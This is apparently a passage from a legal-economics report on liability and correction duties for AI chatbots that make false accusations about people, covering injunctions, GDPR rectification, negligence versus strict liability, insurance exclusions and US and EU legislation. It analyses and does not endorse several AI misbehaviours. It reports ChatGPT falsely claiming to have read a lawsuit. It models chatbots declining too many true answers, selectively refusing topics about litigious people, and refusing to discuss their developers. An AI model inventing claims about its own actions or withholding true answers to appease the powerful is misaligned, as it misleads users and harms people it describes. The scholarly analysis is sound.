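**An injunction** requires a result and normally lets the defendant choose the method. LG München I forbade Google to assert or spread the listed claims about the publishers. In Germany, such an order also covers statements that are the same in substance, so filtering out only the exact sentences would not be enough. Google could check every Overview about the publishers against its sources and block the forbidden claims in any wording. It could also stop showing Overviews for their names, and users would lose little because the ordinary links would remain.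 German courts fine only culpable breaches, so records of careful testing could help Google if a variant still got through. Relying only on model editing or unlearning would be risky, because the claim might return after an update.

A developer that receives a notice in an American defamation case needs to respond reasonably to the particular accusation. If Marie Martin sent evidence that the trial never happened, the developer could block her name while an employee checked the evidence, then replace the block with a filter for the accusation and test the filter with reworded questions. That should be enough under Volokh's approach, which does not require changing the model.

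**A rectification request** is harder to satisfy, because Article 16 entitles her to accurate data. A name filter removes the false claim of a conviction without correcting it, and also hides accurate information about her. The filter could satisfy an erasure request if she preferred to make one. An answer based on reliable sources, with a check that keeps out the conviction, comes much closer to what she asked for. So does a model that describes her work but declines to say whether she has a criminal record.

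A regulator that follows the EDPB and finds that the model itself contains the false data could also demand a change to the model. But the evidence on editing and unlearning is too weak for a regulator to rely on either alone. The regulator could instead order the developer to control the output now and to test each new version with questions about Marie Martin before release.

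## How liability and correction duties change a developer's incentives

To prevent or correct false statements, a developer has to do more engineering work or have its model withhold some answers that users wanted. How much a profit-seeking company will spend on this depends partly on how much the false statements cost it.

### When answering pays

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A user asks a chatbot about a named person. A correct answer is worth b to the developer, for example in subscriptions. A false answer does harm L to the person, and the developer pays for that harm with probability q. Declining to answer earns nothing and costs nothing. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the developer gains on average

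p × b − (1 − p) × q × L

from answering. This is at least zero when

p ≥ qL/(b + qL)

Suppose b is 1 and L is 200, so a false accusation does 200 times as much harm as a correct answer earns.

| Chance that the developer pays (q) | Expected cost of a falsehood (qL) | Chance of being right at which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 200 | 99.5% |

A q of 0.001 is plausible. It would result if one victim in ten learns of the falsehood, one in ten of those sues, and one in ten of those who sue wins full compensation. The developer would then profit from answers that are probably false. The formula works like the confidence threshold of Kalai and colleagues, but uses money instead of test points.

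Liability can also make accuracy worth more to a developer. Suppose a web search raises the chance of a right answer from 95% to 99.8%. When q is 0.001, the search raises the developer's average gain by about 0.06, from 0.94 to just under 1. When q is 1, the developer would decline the question without the search and gain nothing, but with the search it would answer and gain about 0.6 on average. The developer would therefore pay about ten times as much for the same search.

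The incentive model leaves out several things. A developer doesn't know p exactly, and its AI model may be overconfident. The harm ranges from almost nothing for a wrong birthday to a ruined life for a false accusation of murder. Users who notice errors may leave, which gives the developer a reason to avoid errors even when q is zero, although few users will notice a false claim about a stranger. Lawsuits also cost money when the developer wins, as OpenAI did against Mark Walters after almost two years.

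The most important factor missing from the developer's calculation is the value of an answer to everyone else. Suppose a false answer does 200 of harm and a correct one is worth 10 to the developer, the user and the public together. Answering then benefits society on average if the chance of being correct is above 200/210, or about 95%. A developer that earns only 1 from a correct answer and pays for all the harm will answer only above about 99.5%. Full liability can therefore lead developers to withhold too many answers even if courts never make a mistake. In this example, the developer would use the 95% threshold if it paid for a tenth of the harm.

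### Four liability rules

| Rule | What the developer gains most from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No liability after a warning | More disclaimers | The victim bears all the harm |
| Negligence | Better accuracy, up to the standard of care | Little reason to abstain |
| Liability after notice | Faster complaint handling | No protection before a complaint |
| Liability without fault | More abstention at first, better accuracy later | Users lose true answers |

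**No liability after a warning.** If a general warning defeats every claim, the developer can reduce q to almost zero by adding one line of text. It still has commercial reasons to improve accuracy, but none to make the model decline a question about a stranger. If courts counted only warnings about the particular answer, the developer would benefit from a model that expresses doubt when there is reason for it.

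**Negligence.** In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a year, each doing $200 of harm, and software costing $60,000 would stop 750 of them. The software would prevent $150,000 of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A developer that uses it owes nothing for the other 250 accusations.

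Suppose the developer's engineers know of a second check that would stop 200 more false statements at a cost of 30,000. In theory, a court should require that check too, since it would prevent harm of 40,000. But a claimant would first have to find out about it and prove that it works. A negligence rule therefore encourages developers to take the precautions that courts know about and to keep good records of having taken them.

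The economist Steven Shavell identified another limit of negligence law in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It can make people drive carefully, but it gives careful drivers no reason to drive less. A chatbot's equivalent of driving less is declining to answer. If a court examines the training and the checks but not whether the model should have answered, it leaves that decision to the developer. The court could give the developer a reason to have the model decline by treating an accusation without a source as careless in itself.

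Under **liability after notice**, q is zero until somebody complains, and then it jumps. The developer gains most from resolving complaints quickly, often with a name filter. It also has a reason not to look for errors, because finding a false accusation in testing could give it the knowledge that makes it liable. Volokh's proposal avoids some of this by also letting private people sue for careless design.

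Duties to correct personal data have a similar effect. Each rectification request costs the developer money, however many falsehoods the model produces about people who don't complain. The developer will look for the cheapest response the regulator accepts. If that is a name filter, few complainants will get an accurate biography. The GDPR's accuracy principle should work better because it applies before anyone complains, but without a ruling against a chatbot, developers have had little reason to fear it.

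Under liability without fault, disclaimers and records of careful work no longer help the developer. If every victim claimed compensation, the developer would install the second check without anyone having to prove it was feasible, because the check would cost 30,000 and save 40,000. At first, the developer would probably make the model decline more questions, since that is quick to introduce. Later it would have a reason to improve accuracy, because it loses money on every question the model declines.

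Even this rule does not make q equal to 1. If only one victim in ten learns of the falsehood, q cannot exceed 0.1, where the threshold is about 95%. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in a 1998 article on punitive damages that courts should raise damages to offset defendants' chances of escaping liability. If one in ten victims recovers, each would receive ten times the harm. In the illustration, that would raise the threshold back to 99.5% and bring back the excess silence. Without the multiplier, the undetected harm happened to offset the benefit the developer didn't receive, but there is no reason to expect the two to match in practice.

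American courts could seldom apply this rule anyway, given the constitutional limits on defamation law.

### People who never learn what a chatbot wrote

Liability that begins only after notice helps only people who can give notice. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people, 50 of them find out and complain, and the developer fixes the answers about 45. The other 955 are no better off. The 45 are safer in future, but the fix doesn't undo earlier harm, such as losing a flat because the landlord read that the applicant was an arsonist.

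Prominent people are more likely to find out that a model has made false statements about them. A politician has staff who look for mentions, and strangers told Robby Starbuck what they had read about him. A tenant has less reason to ask a chatbot about her own criminal record, and if she did, she might get a harmless answer even if someone else gets a false one. A GDPR access request might uncover an answer stored in a log, but it can't show what the model will generate later.

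The developer is in a much better position to find these errors. It could ask its own model about several thousand private people and check every accusation against reliable sources. Negligence law and the accuracy principle give it some reason to do this, but under a pure notice rule, its safest course is to wait until someone sends it a notice. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting a developer that tests its model and promptly acts on what it finds.

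### Why the developer should pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For invented accusations, this is almost always the developer, because it controls the training, the search system and the checks, and one improvement protects everyone the model might describe. If users had to check each answer instead, millions of people would repeat the same work, and most have little at stake when a stranger is falsely accused.

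Someone falsely accused in a model's answer may never have used the product, so she can't protect herself beforehand by demanding a safer one or taking her business elsewhere. Unless the law makes the developer pay, she bears the loss while the developer earns income from the model's answers.

Legislators have made the same argument about AI in general. A bill summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee warns that society bears the consequences of companies' decisions unless those companies answer for unsafe products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further and states that liability without fault is the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly.

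Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, summarises a comparison by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They argue that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hired, so it should also be liable when it uses AI. The comparison supports applying the same rule to both, not a stricter one to AI, and in the United States an employer of human writers would usually be liable only if somebody had been at fault.

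### What stronger liability could cost

A voter asks whether a mayor has a conviction for bribery, and the model has found reports that make a conviction 97% likely. With the numbers above, the model answers when q is 0.05 and declines when q is 1. When it declines, the voter loses a correct answer about someone in power in 97 of 100 such cases. American law protects statements about public figures partly to prevent this kind of silence, and a rule for chatbots that did not address this problem would remove some of that protection.

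Costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. If checking software and a complaints team cost $5 million a year, a developer with 100 million users pays five cents per user, while one with a million users pays $5. The small developer may leave the market or stop its model from answering questions about people. Either would reduce competition, but a false accusation does just as much harm when it comes from a small company. Exempting small developers would protect competition but leave their victims to bear that harm. Sharing the cost of tests and checking tools seems fairer.

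These objections are strongest when a model reports something that a reliable source supports. They are much weaker when it makes an unsourced accusation, because users lose little if the model omits it. A rule could therefore be strict about unsupported accusations and more lenient about accurate reports of reputable journalism.

### A standard for negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. An assessor would consider what information the system had and what AI of its time could understand, but not why the system made the statement.

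Proof of harm would also be unnecessary. Evans and colleagues argue that tracing a statement's consequences is difficult and expensive, and can miss people who are harmed only indirectly. When a chatbot describes someone to another person, any harm to the person described is usually indirect.

ChatGPT's claim to have read the lawsuit that supposedly accused Walters would almost certainly fail this test, because a system without internet access could have recognised that it had not opened the link. The reader's doubts, the absence of any loss to Walters and the ignorance of OpenAI's staff would make no difference. A chatbot that accurately repeated a mistake in a news article would probably pass, because the paper considers sanctions inappropriate when other sources misled the system. In other cases, the developer or the organisation that deployed the system would be responsible, depending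 on which caused the failure.

Certifiers would apply the standard when testing systems before release, and adjudicators would apply it when ruling on challenged statements afterwards. Certification is more useful for people who never learn what a chatbot wrote about them. A certifier could ask a model about 10,000 ordinary people and count the accusations that no source supports.

The required level of accuracy would rise as the technology improved. This is an advantage over the industry comparison in Walters's case, but only if assessors consider what is feasible and not just what the leading companies already do.

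Evans and colleagues accept that truthfulness standards could make some uses of AI too expensive to offer, and they would normally set the initial requirements low enough to prevent this. But where falsehoods are especially harmful, they think a system should stay out of use until it is accurate enough. A chatbot that screens tenants for criminal records seems to be one such system.

Their main worry is that a government or another powerful group could capture the institutions that decide what is true and use them for propaganda or censorship. They would therefore target only egregious untruths and leave room for reasonable disagreement. This limited standard suits invented convictions, because court records can usually settle whether someone was convicted, but it does not suit claims that a politician is corrupt in some looser sense.

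### Silence and appeasement

A system that writes nothing makes no false statements, and the standard would almost never require it to answer. Evans and colleagues recognise this and want developers to raise two probabilities: that a system gives a true answer when asked, and that the answers it does give are true. Any test of truthfulness should measure both.

Refusing to answer only some questions can also reveal information. If a chatbot writes "I found no convictions" about most people but refuses to discuss the records of a few, a landlord will suspect that those few have convictions. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that refusing to answer protects private information only if the system refuses consistently. A developer that relies on abstention should therefore have the model use the same wording whenever it lacks a reliable source, whatever it might otherwise have guessed.

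A developer can also avoid lawsuits without becoming any more truthful. Suppose every unfavourable answer about a certain billionaire, true or false, brings expected legal costs of s. Answering then pays only if

p × b − (1 − p) × q × L − s ≥ 0

With b at 1 and s at 1.5, the developer declines to answer questions about the billionaire even when it is certain that the answer is right. An invented conviction for the pharmacist adds nothing to the developer's costs, because the pharmacist would never hear about it and so would not sue. The resulting model omits the billionaire's real crimes but still generates false criminal allegations about the pharmacist.

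*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice in his lawsuit against Google. The theory relies on what Google's own AI wrote about the company. If courts accept such evidence, developers will have a good reason to train their models not to discuss the companies that made them. This training would stop the supposed confessions, but it would not prevent false accusations.

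Officials can also pressure developers. The senator's complaint that led Google to withdraw Gemma from a website was justified, but the same pressure could lead a developer to suppress a true statement. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, that addresses part of this problem. It would let citizens sue if a federal employee pushed an AI company to limit outputs in ways that violated First Amendment rights. The bill had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026.

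Researchers could test whether a developer appeases people who threaten to sue. They would ask its model about people with documented convictions, half of whom are known for making such threats, and about similar people without convictions. A truthful model would report real convictions at about the same rate whether or not the person was known for threatening to sue, and would invent almost none. If the model refused to answer far more often about people known for such threats, the developer would probably be protecting itself.

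### How developers have responded

No court is known to have awarded damages, so developers have so far been responding to bad publicity and the fear of future costs. Their known responses are narrow. For example, OpenAI added name filters, Google added caution to its summaries about the Munich publishers, and Meta gave Starbuck an advisory role. The false claim about Wolf River Electric did not quickly disappear from Google's results even after the company sued.

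These incidents fit the prediction for complaint-based rules because the fixes mostly helped people who had lawyers or publicity. But a few cases can't establish the pattern, and corrections for private people would rarely reach the news. At least one fix, OpenAI's block on Jonathan Zittrain's name, did not follow a complaint.

Broader improvements are harder to attribute to the law. Models make fewer errors now that they decline to answer more often and search the web more, but developers also have reason to make those changes because customers want accurate answers. Comparing different types of error over time might separate the causes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presented the July 2026 ruling in that case as raising the prospect of liability for AI's false statements. If that prospect affects how Google builds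 its products, false claims that people committed crimes should have declined more since then than harmless errors such as wrong birthdays. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Risk warnings in company filings would be weaker evidence, because lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk, including those that managers do nothing about.

### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have responded more visibly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes insurers, courts and regulators as making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Many American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which includes a section called Coverage B that pays for "personal and advertising injury", including defamation.

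In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can choose whether to use them. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, known as Coverage B, according to MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*. Either form would leave a business without Coverage B if its chatbot falsely called someone a fraudster.

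Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. MoneyGeek warns that businesses don't automatically get replacement cover. Technology, cyber or specialised AI policies may pay for some of the same risks, but none is a direct substitute. Fenwick finds that insurers exclude AI risks more often than they expressly cover them.

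Insurers avoid risks they can't price, and with no known damages award they have little to base a price on, so the exclusions don't prove that claims are common.

A business that loses its cover has to pay for its chatbot's falsehoods itself, which gives it more reason to be careful. But a local estate agent who licenses a chatbot can't retrain the model, and can only choose another supplier, stop the chatbot from answering questions about people or switch it off. If the agent has few assets, the victim will collect little of a large judgment, and the threat of liability will be a much weaker deterrent.

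Insurance could help more if premiums depended on performance. An insurer might charge less to cover a chatbot that rarely invents accusations in an independent test. Businesses would then prefer such chatbots, and developers would have a reason to build them. A policy that excludes all AI-related claims doesn't give developers that incentive.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court for harm those systems cause. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury".

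Under the bill's negligence standard, developers would have to take reasonable care in designing a system and warning about its risks. They would also be liable, even without fault, for a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

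Some of its details would help people whom chatbots falsely accuse. They could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Terms of use could not waive their rights or rule out a particular forum, so a developer would find it harder to send a case to arbitration, where Jeffery Battle's case was sent.

Other parts of the bill would invite disputes. Its findings state that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", so a developer would argue that an accusation in a chatbot's answer is speech and therefore outside the law. Courts would still have to apply the constitutional fault requirements, and the bill does not amend Section 230. The bill also excuses a developer from warning about a risk that is obvious to the user, although the victim of defamation is usually someone else.

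It is also unclear whether companies could sue. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant covers corporations. But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and government attorneys, so Wolf River Electric might have no claim.

BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. No later action had been found by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

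Newer proposals focus on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used a hearing on 30 September 2026 to promote a forthcoming bill on attacks by such agents, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A person defamed by a chatbot is also a third party, but a law on agents' actions may not cover a chatbot's statements.

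### The two European directives

The AI Liability Directive, one of two directives on liability that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have harmonised rules on disclosing evidence and on the burden of proof in ordinary fault-based claims. In the model's terms, it would have raised q by making carelessness easier to prove. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes, so national law still governs those questions.

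The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive. It took effect in December 2024, and its stricter standards apply from 9 December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes developers liable for defects without proof of fault.

The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, so it does not cover reputational harm by itself. Under its recitals, purely economic loss and privacy breaches do not trigger liability on their own either. A pharmacist who loses her job over an invented conviction therefore can't use the directive to recover her wages. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* points out that companies can't use it at all.

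She might have a claim if the accusation made her ill. Personal injury includes psychological damage that doctors recognise and certify, and compensation can include lost income. She would have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness. The European Law Institute expects causation to be difficult to prove when an output only prompts another person to act, such as when an employer reads an accusation and dismisses someone.

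She would also have to deal with the directive's rule that information is not a product. The European Law Institute considers a recipe that gives the time for leaving a horseradish poultice on the skin as eight hours instead of eight minutes. It suggests that product liability should not apply if an AI system displays somebody else's post containing the error, but that the system's developer should be liable for the injury if the system generates the recipe. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this. The distinction resembles the one American lawyers draw between repeated and invented accusations.

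Warnings would count for less under the directive than they did in Walters's case because, under its recitals, a warning cannot make a defective product safe. This helps only people whose damage the directive covers. Someone who has lost only a job or their reputation still has to rely on the GDPR or on national defamation and personality law, which the directive leaves unchanged.
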